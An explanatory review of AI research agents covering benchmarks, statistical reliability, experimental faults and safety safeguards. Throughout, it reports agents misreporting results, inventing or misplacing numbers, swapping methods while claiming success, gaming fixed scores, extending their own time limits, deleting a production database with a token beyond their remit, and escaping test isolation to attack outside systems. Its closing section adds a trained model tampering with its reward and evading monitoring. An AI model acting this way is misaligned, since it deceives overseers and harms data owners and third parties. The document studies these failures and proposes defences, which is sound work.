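Earlier benchmarks concentrated on machine learning, where the whole experiment is software. MLE-bench, from 2024, compares agents with human entrants in 75 Kaggle contests. The best agent at its release, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the contests. PaperBench, from 2025, has agents replicate 20 conference papers from scratch, and a judge marks the results against rubrics written with the papers' authors. The best score at its release was 21.0%. Both scores come from models that are now far out of date.

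*EXP-Bench* (2025) contains 461 tasks from 51 influential AI papers. In each task, the agent is given a research question from a paper and has to design the experiment, write the code, run it and draw a conclusion. The agents tested got individual parts right in up to about 35% of cases, but completed only 0.5% of experiments correctly from start to finish. Scores fall sharply when every part must be right. An agent with a 30% chance on each of four independent parts would get all four right only 0.8% of the time.

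Hans and Bilionis (July 2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, gave coding agents the text of four papers and any data, but not the authors' code. In 12 runs, the agents recorded 158 results to replicate and matched all of them.

Much of the agent's success comes from the harness. According to Hans and Bilionis, an agent with only a prompt often stops after part of the paper, loses its place, or counts a figure copied from the paper as its own result. Their workflow makes the agent list every result to replicate and store the evidence for each one in files. The agent can't end the task just by saying it is done, because separate checks reject a match if, for example, there is no record of the run that produced it.

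This perfect score is much easier to reach than one on *NatureBench*, because the agents knew the published answers, divided each paper into targets themselves, and chose the rule for what counted as a match. Three of the papers are also from 2016 and 2017, and many people have since implemented their methods, so the models had probably seen similar code in training. The study is good evidence that agents can repeat known computational work under strict record-keeping, but weak evidence that they can do new research.

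### Work that experts would accept

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, tested models on jobs its own staff do. The first round, in October, covered six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the work as they would a colleague's. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over.

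In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. They warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. For instance, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

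In the November round, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the staff standard on any task. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be cautious about using language models as judges.

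The result of zero tasks understates what models can do, because Epoch removes tasks they can already complete. It had dropped a simple chart-making task after Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart in one try most of the time. The gap between the two leading models is more informative, and a laboratory that chose between them by their general benchmark scores would have missed it. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index of general benchmarks (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two models roughly tie on that index but are 17 points apart on Epoch's own work.

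Epoch also tested whether agents can invent a machine-learning method as good as a recent one that the models had never seen. The human method lets a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, even though they used thousands of dollars of GPU time on experiments. The test compared the agents with a single paper, whose researchers had picked a problem on which they succeeded.

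### How much comes from the model and how much from its tools

A benchmark score measures the whole agent, so the effect of one part can be isolated only by changing it and keeping the rest the same. Nine of the 12 models in *NatureBench* ran in the same harness, Claude Code, with the same time limit. The share of papers they matched ranged from 13.3% to 47.8%, so changing only the model can shift the score by more than 34 percentage points. Claude Code may suit Anthropic's own models best, but that cannot explain GLM-5.2's 12-point lead over its predecessor, GLM-5.1. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash ran in their own companies' harnesses, so comparing them with the other nine mixes the effects of model and harness.

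Changing the tools while keeping the same model gives less predictable results. In tests by Mak and colleagues, access to a shell raised every score. But Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* that web search barely improved experimental design. They gave seven models the problem, related work and method from 300 machine-learning papers, and had each model plan the experiments with and without search. A judge scored each plan out of 30 by comparing it with the paper's own.

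Search made no significant difference for five of the models, but GPT-5.2's score fell from 18.22 points to 16.77. It gained 0.52 points in total for its choice of datasets, existing methods to compare against, and measures, but lost 1.97 for planning the experiments themselves. The search results may have led it to focus on details. Liu and colleagues then built a harness that divides planning into fixed stages, with specific tools and rules for each, and scores rose by an average of 2.8 points across six models. These models date from 2025, and the judge could have marked down a sound plan for differing from the published one. Still, the models seem to have gained more from being told when and how to use a tool than from just having it.

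Results in chemistry are also uneven. ChemCrow's tools helped GPT-4 mainly on harder problems. ChemToolAgent, a 2024 extension of ChemCrow, did not consistently beat the same models without tools. Specialist tools helped with tasks such as predicting a synthesis, but the main difficulty in exam-style questions was reasoning correctly, which chemistry tools cannot do for the model. How the model receives a result also matters. GPT-5.2 did worse on the water-chemistry questions when the simulator's report was in a file.

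### Why one success proves little

A chemist who watches an agent complete an experiment once has learned that it can do so, but not how often it will. As with the steps of a long task, $n$ independent runs all succeed with probability $p^n$, where $p$ is now the success rate per run. If $p^n$ is below 5%, such a streak would be surprising, so the lowest success rate that still fits the evidence is about

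$$0.05^{1/n}.$$

If an agent succeeds in its only test run, the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is 5%, which rules out almost nothing. After ten successes without a failure, the bound is 74%. A chemist would need 59 flawless runs to be reasonably confident that the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time.

A benchmark average doesn't show how reliably an agent does any particular task. One agent that averages 60% may complete the same 60% of tasks every time and always fail the others. A laboratory could then find out which tasks it can do and rely on it for those. Another may have a 60% chance on every task, so it would do the same task correctly five times in a row only $0.6^5$, or 8%, of the time. If each task runs only once, both agents get about the same score.

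Many benchmarks run each task only once. *PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 model configurations on 200 scientific tasks, including 40 from *EXP-Bench* in which agents only designed the experiment. The agent worked with a simulated researcher, who either approved its approach and reviewed its results or answered questions about an incomplete request. Four versions of the researcher had a detailed personality, and a fifth did not. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 51.0 out of 100 with the fifth.

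GPT-5.5 scored 43.5 with the plain researcher and averaged 37.6 with the other four, while GPT-5 mini's score rose from 26.4 to 31.6 in the same comparison. Perhaps the researcher's personality affects these models in opposite ways, but chance could explain part of the change, because nearly every model had only one try at each task with each researcher. Wu and colleagues note that their error margins account for the choice of tasks but not for how an agent's score might vary if it tried again. Each model also played the researcher it was working with, so a weak model had a weak partner.

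In the replication study, repeated runs on the same paper all succeeded but differed in how the agents divided the paper into targets, how closely they matched the published numbers, how long they took, and how many earlier attempts they discarded. Hans and Bilionis could see these differences because their workflow stored a record of every run.

Tests are easy to repeat in software, where each run can start from a fresh copy of the files, but repeating them in a physical lab can be impractical. One round of Google's aptamer experiment took about ten days, so running 59 rounds one after another would take more than a year and a half.

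## How experiments that run can still be wrong

An agent can finish the same experiment 59 times in a row and be wrong every time if its code never tests the hypothesis. Software can also signal success when it has failed. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), two agents tried out the study's software for 65.5 hours and found more than a dozen false signals of success. For example, one simulation exited normally despite a fatal error in its input. The researchers then made it a rule to judge success by what a program had produced.

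That rule catches an empty file but not a full one produced by the wrong experiment. The agent can introduce such errors when it turns the plan into code, separates test data from training data, decides what to measure, records the numbers or tries to raise a score.

### An independent test of The AI Scientist

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran the first version of The AI Scientist with GPT-4o on a problem they chose themselves, cutting the energy use of recommender systems (programs that predict, for instance, which films a person will like). They supplied a working script, a set of film ratings and two starting ideas, and the system added ten more ideas.

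Five of the 12 experiments failed because the system could not fix its own code. The other seven each led to a paper, which cost about $6 and took about 3.5 hours of human work. Four of the seven papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

One of the starting ideas concerned k-fold cross-validation, which estimates how well a model predicts. It splits the data into $k$ parts, trains the model $k$ times with a different part held back for testing each time, and averages the scores. A variant called e-fold saves energy by choosing the number of parts, $e$, during the run. The experiment was supposed to compare $e$ = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but the system's code kept $e$ at 2 throughout. The system also never reran the baseline, ordinary k-fold, and e-fold appeared to perform better. Beel and colleagues call this outcome impossible because e-fold cannot perform better than k-fold.

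A simple check in the harness could have caught both faults by requiring four different values of $e$ and a fresh baseline in the log. The system's reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers but missed the most serious flaws. It read only the text of each paper, so it could not detect that $e$ never changed.

GPT-4o is far out of date, and current agents crash much less often. But agents with newer models have also run experiments that differed from the plan.

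### When the agent changes the experiment

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn a machine-learning idea into a paper with little human help. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the experiments and evaluated the results, and Claude Code wrote and ran the code. Two of the ideas involved world models, which learn to predict what will happen next in an environment. Another involved jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

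| Idea | Outcome | Main causes given |
|---|---|---|
| Teach agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi | Failed during the experiment | The agent simplified the method and kept returning to an outdated library |
| Plan by tree search in a world model with random events | Failed at evaluation | The agent dropped the tree search, and the test was too easy |
| Train a world model on an image-reading model's view of a scene instead of on pixels | Failed at evaluation | The agent rebuilt the baseline incorrectly and trained it on unsuitable data |
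| Detect jailbreaks from inconsistent answers | The detector failed, but a paper about the failure was accepted | The agent ignored a data field and lost track of earlier work |

In the tree-search attempt, training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour, and the cloud service had a time limit, so Claude Code rewrote the program to use "a simpler Actor-Critic approach", a standard method without the tree search. The new code ran, but it no longer tested the idea. The original code would not have tested it well either, because both the new method and the baseline avoided nearly every accident in the chosen game, which left no difference to measure. The agent also used only one random seed.

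In the other world-model attempt, the log shows that the code passed "dummy zero rewards" to the part of the program that learns which situations are good, so that part learned nothing. Because the baseline performed 95% below published results, beating it would have been little evidence that a new method worked.

A jailbreak detector missed between 85% and 98% of harmful prompts. After the first poor results, an agent changed the research question to why the detection method fails, and a conference for AI-written research accepted the paper. People still had to point out faulty outputs and statistically insignificant results that the agents had overlooked.

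Trehan and Chopra suspect that models report success too readily because their training rewards them for being agreeable. They did not test this explanation, and four attempts are too few to show how common each cause is.

An independent auditor can catch a changed experiment by comparing the code with the plan. In the tree-search attempt, a separate evaluation agent flagged the substitution and called the method's name "a misnomer". Agents should also run controls, reproducing a known result before testing anything new, which would have exposed the broken baseline. Ablations can reveal a component that does nothing even though the code runs. For example, removing CodeScientist's unused graph of facts would have left the score unchanged.

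### Test data in the wrong place

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for leaks of test data in two research systems, the open-source Agent Laboratory and the template-free AI Scientist. They invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes, so that it could not be in any model's training data. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a perfect classifier should match only about 80% or 70% of these labels, so a much higher score would suggest that the labels had leaked to the system.

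Neither system looked at the test labels in any of its 20 runs. The AI Scientist reported 100% accuracy in three runs because it had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own. Some of its papers did not mention this.

Test results did leak into a later step, when each system chose which experiment to report. Luo and colleagues gave the systems sets of five finished experiments, then reversed the test scores so that the best experiment in training had the worst test score. The AI Scientist then chose the best experiment in training 31.5% of the time, down from 82%, and the worst one in training 49% of the time, up from zero, which shows that it was selecting on test scores. Withholding the test data until the agent has made its choice would prevent this.

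Information can also leak from one run to another. The UK research agency ARIA found that agents sometimes looked through the logs of earlier attempts instead of doing their own experiments (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026, *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*). Starting each run from a clean state, without old logs or shared folders, prevents this.

### Choosing the measure or the run afterwards

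Luo and colleagues also offered the two systems a choice of two equally valid accuracy measures and altered the test labels so that one measure made the results look better. They found no sign that either system deliberately picked that measure. But Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order in which the measures were listed. With one order it used only the first measure in all 20 runs, and with the other it used both measures in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist sometimes substituted a measure of its own.

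Other cases show more clearly that results can shape what an agent reports. In the test by Beel and colleagues, one experiment was supposed to save energy. The agent's paper reported success because prediction error had fallen and training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although memory use had gone up. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, from a test called InnovationEval. Agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they knew about it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once evaluators removed the selection.

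Writing down the measure and the number of runs in advance makes later changes to them visible, but only to someone who reads the log, because the paper may report just one run out of, say, 40.

Luo and colleagues measured how much the log helps an auditor. Their auditor, a Gemini model, checked 200 projects for each of four faults, and half of those projects had the fault. Some faults were too rare to find naturally, so the researchers planted them. The table gives the percentage of projects the auditor classified correctly, where guessing would score 50.

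| Fault | Paper only | Paper, log and code |
|---|---|---|
| Biased choice of benchmark | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Test data used in training | 45.5 | 80.0 |
| Misused measure | 49.0 | 73.5 |
| Selection by test score | 53.5 | 70.0 |

With only the paper, the auditor performed close to chance. With the log and code, it flagged 78% of the faulty projects, but also 30% of the sound ones. If only one project in ten were faulty, about 78% of the projects it flagged would be sound. An audit like this can help people choose which projects to check, but it should not be used on its own to reject work. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites later figures from the same line of work, in which accuracy was 53.7% with the paper alone and 81.5% with the other records.

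### Invented and misplaced numbers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied papers from a benchmark called *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. A GPT-6 Astra judge passed 21 of the 135 follow-ups on research integrity. One follow-up reported 400 rounds of training, but the log recorded 320. Another reported ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

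The judge ran on GPT-6 Astra and may have favoured its own model, since the agent running on that model wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed. To test this, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again. Claude also ranked OpenAI's agents first, but it passed 12 of the 30 papers while the first judge had passed six, so the ranking looks more reliable than the pass rate.

The researchers then checked 256 numbers by hand. Of the 53 that lacked support, 47 appeared in the agent's files but described something else, and six did not appear there at all. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that about 81% of unsupported numbers are of the first kind. For example, one paper gave 1.57 as a measure of extra operations in a quantum circuit, but in the files 1.57 was the time in seconds that a step took.

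*Agon* (2026) describes a system with the same problem on a larger scale. After 146 rounds of research on three computer clusters, the system's writing stage repeatedly fetched the wrong data files, even though people had organised them.

Other agents do invent results. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that 77% of papers by Kimi Code contradicted the agent's own files or settings, compared with 31% for Claude Code and 5% for OpenAI's Codex. Kimi Code made up results or reported baselines it had never run. Claude Code occasionally invented results when an experiment failed. Codex often presented its work as a pilot study, so it claimed less.

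Some researchers plant faults to see what agents do when a result is missing or wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compares visible faults, such as a timeout, with corrupted values that look normal. For example, an absorbance of 0.42 might arrive as 0.24. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) makes real files, databases and commands fail at chosen points, but always leaves another way to finish the task, so an agent never has to invent anything. A third test, SciIntegrity-Bench, puts agents in deliberately difficult situations. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports that 34.2% of the test's 231 runs ended in failure or flawed output, which is weak evidence of how often agents go wrong in ordinary work.

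The remedy for both invented and misplaced numbers is to trace every number to the file it came from. Searching for the number alone is not enough, because in the sample such a search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares words. If $C$ is the set of words around a number in the paper and $E$ the set of words attached to a matching entry in the files, the score is

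$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}.$$

Suppose a number has five words around it. A four-word entry that shares three of them scores $3/(\sqrt{6}\sqrt{5}) \approx 0.55$. A 12-word entry that shares only one scores $1/(\sqrt{16}\sqrt{5}) \approx 0.11$, just below the threshold of 0.12. The checker then repeats the search with up to ten slightly different values, such as 0.4581 and 0.4585 in place of 0.4583. It certifies the number only if the true value scores higher than every decoy.

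People agreed with the checker on 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only about a third of the correct numbers, so a missing certification is not evidence of fraud. Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 95% of the correct numbers but also 19 of the 47 misplaced ones. In data kept aside for testing, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were correct.

### Gaming a fixed score

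Reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the intended task, becomes possible whenever the evaluator's score and the researcher's goal can come apart. Suppose a hydrologist wants a faster program for simulating floods. The evaluator runs 20 test cases and computes

$$S = \frac{T_{\text{old}}}{T_{\text{new}}},$$

where $T$ is the running time, and gives zero if any answer is more than 1% off. The old program takes 600 seconds. An agent that improves the calculation might cut this to 200 seconds and score 3. An agent that stores the 20 correct answers in a table might take 0.01 seconds and score 60,000, but its program would be useless for a new river. A search that keeps the highest score will keep the table.

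*Infinity Machine* (2026) reports four incidents of gaming in a system that improves solutions to research problems. In two of them, the agents had described the exploit in their own notes before the operator found it in the scores. One group listed a loophole under "review risk". Reading the notes takes little effort and can catch gaming, though it might have missed the other two incidents. For the flood program, a second remedy is to test the winning version on rivers the agent has never seen. Agents in the same system also reported faults in the operator's code that they could have exploited.

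Gaming seems rarer in open-ended research. In *Into the Unknown*, checks for hard-coded results failed 1% of the time, while checks of whether the code matched the paper failed 52%. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found no significant reward hacking in two case studies, where the agents dropped attractive claims in favour of negative results. These tasks had no single score to maximise, so the results are weak evidence of how agents behave in a search with a fixed score.

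### What rerunning can show

Rerunning an analysis from a clean state is most useful for catching results that are out of date. Barnes gives the example of an agent that edits the script for step 2 of a project without telling anyone. Step 8 still uses the old output, so its result no longer matches the code. Deleting all the outputs and running every step again exposes the mismatch.

In *XScientist*, Jixiang Luo (2026) tested which faults rerunning an experiment detects. The XScientist system stores each experiment as a package of code, results and a record of how they are connected. Luo ran 20 small classification experiments on a public breast-cancer dataset, and all 20 packages gave the same results when rerun. Luo then damaged copies of each package in six ways, creating 120 faulty copies.

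Re-execution rejected only 40 of the 120 altered copies of the experiments, those with a changed result or missing code. It accepted 20 whose code had an extra print statement that did not affect the result, and 60 with damaged records. Re-execution combined with checks on the files and records detected all 120 and accepted all the originals. Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes, also detected all 120, but it shows which file changed, not which rule the change broke. A person had specified the experiments, so the test did not cover an agent's own research.

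A conclusion can be wrong even if the experiment reruns successfully, because the same code with the same data repeats the same mistake. The AI Scientist's e-fold experiment could rerun with $e$ fixed at 2, and the flood program's table would return the same 20 answers. Someone who controls all the files can also invent a consistent history. Testing the conclusion requires new data, a control that could prove it wrong, or a second program written from the plan independently of the first.

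Rerunning an agent's tests has the same weakness if the tests cannot fail. Barnes recommends breaking the code on purpose, for instance by changing a "less than" sign to "greater than", and checking that at least one test fails. This check matters most when the same agent wrote both the code and the tests. Barnes also proposes a six-level scale for trust in AI-assisted analyses. At the top level, independent researchers have regenerated the results, but the scale deliberately does not rate whether those results are accurate.

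### Can agents check their own science?

*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) proposes dividing the work between an agent and a person. The agent writes a mathematical model and its assumptions, then derives the answer as a proof in Lean, a language whose software checks every step. The person approves or rejects the assumptions and checks that the conclusion answers the original question.

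The researchers tried this on four small problems, such as estimating the number of fish in a lake and predicting when a cup of coffee will cool to 60 degrees. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all four. The proofs were 115 to 428 lines long, and a person had to read 16 to 97 of those lines. Most cases took more than one review, and one agent needed six on the fish problem.

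Lean can show that a conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. A proof that assumed all eight of Google's pipettes dispensed exactly 12 microlitres of dye could have been valid yet reached a false conclusion. Medvedev and colleagues therefore think that people must still judge whether the assumptions are true. The team's tasks were much simpler than most research, where there could be many assumptions and a doubtful one could be hard to spot.

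ARIA's experiments give some support for optimism. Rowstron and Chadha put agents in five virtual worlds with made-up laws of nature, about five rules in each, and let them experiment for up to 24 hours. GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world and all but one in the world of cause and effect. It could not have remembered these rules, so it had to form hypotheses and test them against its own results without human help. In the other three worlds, neither GPT-5.5 nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three rules.

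The scoring did not penalise false rules, so an agent that found three real rules and invented two got the same score as one that found only those three. The scores also came from the best of three runs. The study shows that agents can discover rules by experiment, but it does not measure whether they can identify which of their conclusions are wrong.

Agents that check other agents provide more direct evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a coordinating agent told to double-check its helpers caught all five cases in which they invented or misrepresented results. Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous research*, split a physics project into 47 sessions that shared only files, so later sessions could review earlier work without seeing the conversation that produced it. In the pilot stage, people stepped in only when the agent failed to reproduce published results.

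*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found that, on 100 research tasks, agents often recognised a problem, such as a broken baseline, and carried on anyway. The study calls for a check that the agent does not control. A harness can make agents act on the errors they notice by blocking a paper's release until a separate reviewer, with the raw logs, has cleared each objection. A reviewer with only the files may still miss a wrong assumption about the physical world, such as how much liquid a pipette delivered, so a person or a new measurement has to check such assumptions.

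## Code that does more than the experiment needs

An agent can run an experiment correctly and still delete a researcher's field notes. Those notes may be impossible to replace, whereas a researcher who finds a wrong result can run the experiment again.

Suppose an ecologist asks an agent to plot ten years of bird counts, and the agent's script runs under the ecologist's account on a shared computer. When the script tries to open, change or delete a file, the operating system checks whether the account has permission, but it has no information about what the ecologist asked for. The script could therefore delete a thesis, fill the research group's disk or send data to an outside server if the account is allowed to do so. A dedicated tool such as measure_absorbance is much narrower, because the agent can only use it to take a measurement.

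This freedom also makes code useful. The agents Mak and colleagues tested did best with a shell, apparently because it gave them access to everything on the computer. An instruction in the prompt makes some actions less likely, but the agent's account still permits them. Preventing them requires limits that the agent's code cannot change.

### Runaway processes and full disks

The 2024 version of The AI Scientist ran with almost no sandboxing. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes one run in which the system wrote an experiment script that launched itself again, and the number of Python processes kept growing until a person stepped in. In another, the system changed the script to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model in training, after every update, and the checkpoints took up nearly a terabyte. When experiments exceeded their time limit, the system sometimes tried to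 lengthen the limit instead of shortening the run.

Small mistakes in code can grow this quickly. If every process starts two more after one second, the total after $n$ seconds is

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^n = 2^{n+1} - 1,$$

which is 63 after five seconds and about two million after 20. Checkpoints add up more slowly, but a small model with 10 million parameters can take 120 megabytes to save in full, so saving it after each of 8,000 updates would use 960 gigabytes.

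Lu and colleagues see the longer time limits as a possible safety problem, because the system bypassed the experimenters' constraint. Sakana AI's released code suggests a milder explanation. The system's job was to edit the experiment script, which a separate program then ran. In an earlier version of the code, the time limit that the system changed seems to have been inside that script. The released prompts don't mention a time limit. The relaunch could also be a misunderstanding. The prompt gave the command that would start the experiment after each edit, and a model could read this as a request to put the command in the script. The checkpoints were probably just wasteful.

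This reply is convincing about the relaunch and the checkpoints, but less so about the time limit. The version the system edited may have contained a comment about the limit, and the released files do not include that version.

A rule might not have been enough anyway. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Dharna, Lu and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on The AI Scientist, collected 26 surprising results from AI research. They argue that a system under pressure to raise a score exploits limits like any other part of its environment. This can happen without anything like an intention to break rules. In 2002, for example, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal. It produced a radio receiver instead, which scored well by picking up signals from nearby computers.

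Whichever explanation is right for The AI Scientist, the remedy is to set limits where the agent cannot change them. The released version already sets its time limit in the program that runs the script. The table lists the main limits.

| What to cap | What can enforce the cap | What happens at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Number of processes | Operating system | New processes fail to start |
| Memory | Operating system | The system stops the program |
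| Disk space | Operating system | Further writes fail |
| Running time | Harness or cluster queue | The run ends |
| Spending | The service provider | The provider refuses further requests |

A limit has to cover every process the agent starts. If the harness stops only the original script after two hours, a copy that the script launched may keep running. The usual solution is a container, which isolates a group of processes and applies one set of limits to all of them. Lu and colleagues recommend using containers, limiting storage, and blocking internet access except to Semantic Scholar.

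Limits can also end a sound experiment before it finishes, so the agent should know what they are. If 100 training steps take nine seconds, 100,000 will take two and a half hours. An agent that knows it has a two-hour limit can time 100 steps first and plan a shorter run.

### Deleted data

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a startup that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, said a single request to the cloud provider Railway removed the database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the outage lasted 30 hours.

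Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes an agent that hit a credential problem during a routine task, searched local files for a token, and used the one it found to delete a storage volume. PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed this, and Railway's API did not require confirmation. Railway later said it had recovered the data, and it added a delay to deletions.

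When asked to explain its actions, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken explicit rules against destructive actions. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* advises caution about some of the details because they come from the chatbot. A log of the agent's requests is better evidence than its explanation, because a model produces explanations of its actions the same way it produces any other text.

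A backup protects data from an agent only if the agent cannot delete the backup too. Railway kept PocketOS's backups in the same volume as the database, so one request removed both. In November, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, while handling a request to renumber pages (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*). But Dropbox still had earlier versions of the files, which Claude could not reach.

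A test copy can also be linked to the original files. Cross describes a case from September in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 real project files in 103 seconds, despite instructions to change only a test copy. A Windows junction, a link that makes a folder stored in one place appear in another, led Claude to misjudge where the test copy ended. It is safer to let the agent's account read the original data, such as the ecologist's bird counts, but not change or delete it, and to give the agent a separate folder for output.

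The second protection is a narrow credential, which allows only the actions a task needs, on only the data it needs, and preferably expires soon afterwards. PocketOS had created its token to manage web domains. If the token had worked only for that, the deletion would have failed whatever the agent decided to do. However, someone has to work out in advance what each task needs, and some services offer only one kind of key.

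The third protection is to have a person confirm an action before it takes effect. Since July 2026, an MCP tool can ask for confirmation in the middle of a call without keeping a connection open. Suppose the ecologist's agent calls an invented tool, delete_records, to remove duplicate bird counts:

1. The server finds that the request matches 41,000 of the 43,000 records.
2. It deletes nothing yet. It returns a result of the type "input_required" with the question "Delete 41,000 of 43,000 records?"
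3. The client shows the question to the ecologist, who expected a few dozen duplicates and answers no.
4. The client sends the original call again, with the answer in a field called "inputResponses", and the server leaves the records alone.

Under the old design, the server needed an open connection to ask such a question. This made confirmation difficult for Supabase, whose MCP server keeps no sessions. Model Context Protocol quotes the company's head of product welcoming the change, which would let Supabase's tools ask the user before running a query that deletes data.

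A confirmation request in an MCP tool protects only against deletions made through that tool. An agent with a shell and a suitable token can bypass it and send the deletion straight to the database. The service that holds the data should therefore require confirmation itself, or delay deletions as Railway now does.

### Models that acted outside their tests

An agent with internet access can also affect other people's computers. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, each disclosed that models had acted on outside systems during security tests. These tests measure agents' abilities by having them attack practice targets. The models had some of their usual safeguards reduced or switched off.

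The agents reached the internet for a different reason in each case. OpenAI had meant to isolate its models, but they got around the controls. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An outside partner had built Anthropic's tests, and a configuration mistake left them connected to the internet. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools.

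UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

These figures do not measure how often a research agent would do something similar, because the models were told to attack a practice target rather than to do a task like plotting the ecologist's bird counts. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely it is outside these conditions.

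Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) attributes the incidents to both an operational failure and the models' behaviour. Operationally, Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Motivated reasoning let the models keep believing that the systems they had reached were simulated, and the models were also willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

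In July, Anthropic described three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they saw was a simulation. In a later assessment that adds a fourth incident, Anthropic (2026) says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote.

The researchers tested this by restarting models from points in the recorded runs and editing the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

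Newer models do better but still need other protections. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic warns that these rates may not carry over to real systems.

Both parts of the diagnosis seem right, but isolation is the easier part to fix. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been closed to the internet as intended. A closed network does not depend on the model understanding its situation. But OpenAI's incident shows that a capable model can defeat poor isolation, so the model's behaviour still matters.

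Tasks that looked impossible added to the problem. The test behind OpenAI's incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other without permission. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. A research agent can end up in a similar position if the dataset it needs has gone offline. Its instructions should therefore say that it may stop and report the problem, and doing so should not score lower than cheating.

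### Training on exploitable tasks

Anthropic suspected that flaws in training had contributed to the models' behaviour. Some reinforcement learning environments give models high scores for cheating (reward hacking).

For *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained a model about the size of Claude Opus on 80 real training environments that they knew models could exploit. They then put it into simulated security tests, where another language model produced the results of the trained model's tool calls, so no real system was at risk. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to other organisations. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring.

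The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack in the simulations. Several public Claude models were also tested, and none misbehaved to the same degree. The difference between the two versions is good evidence that training on exploitable environments caused the change.

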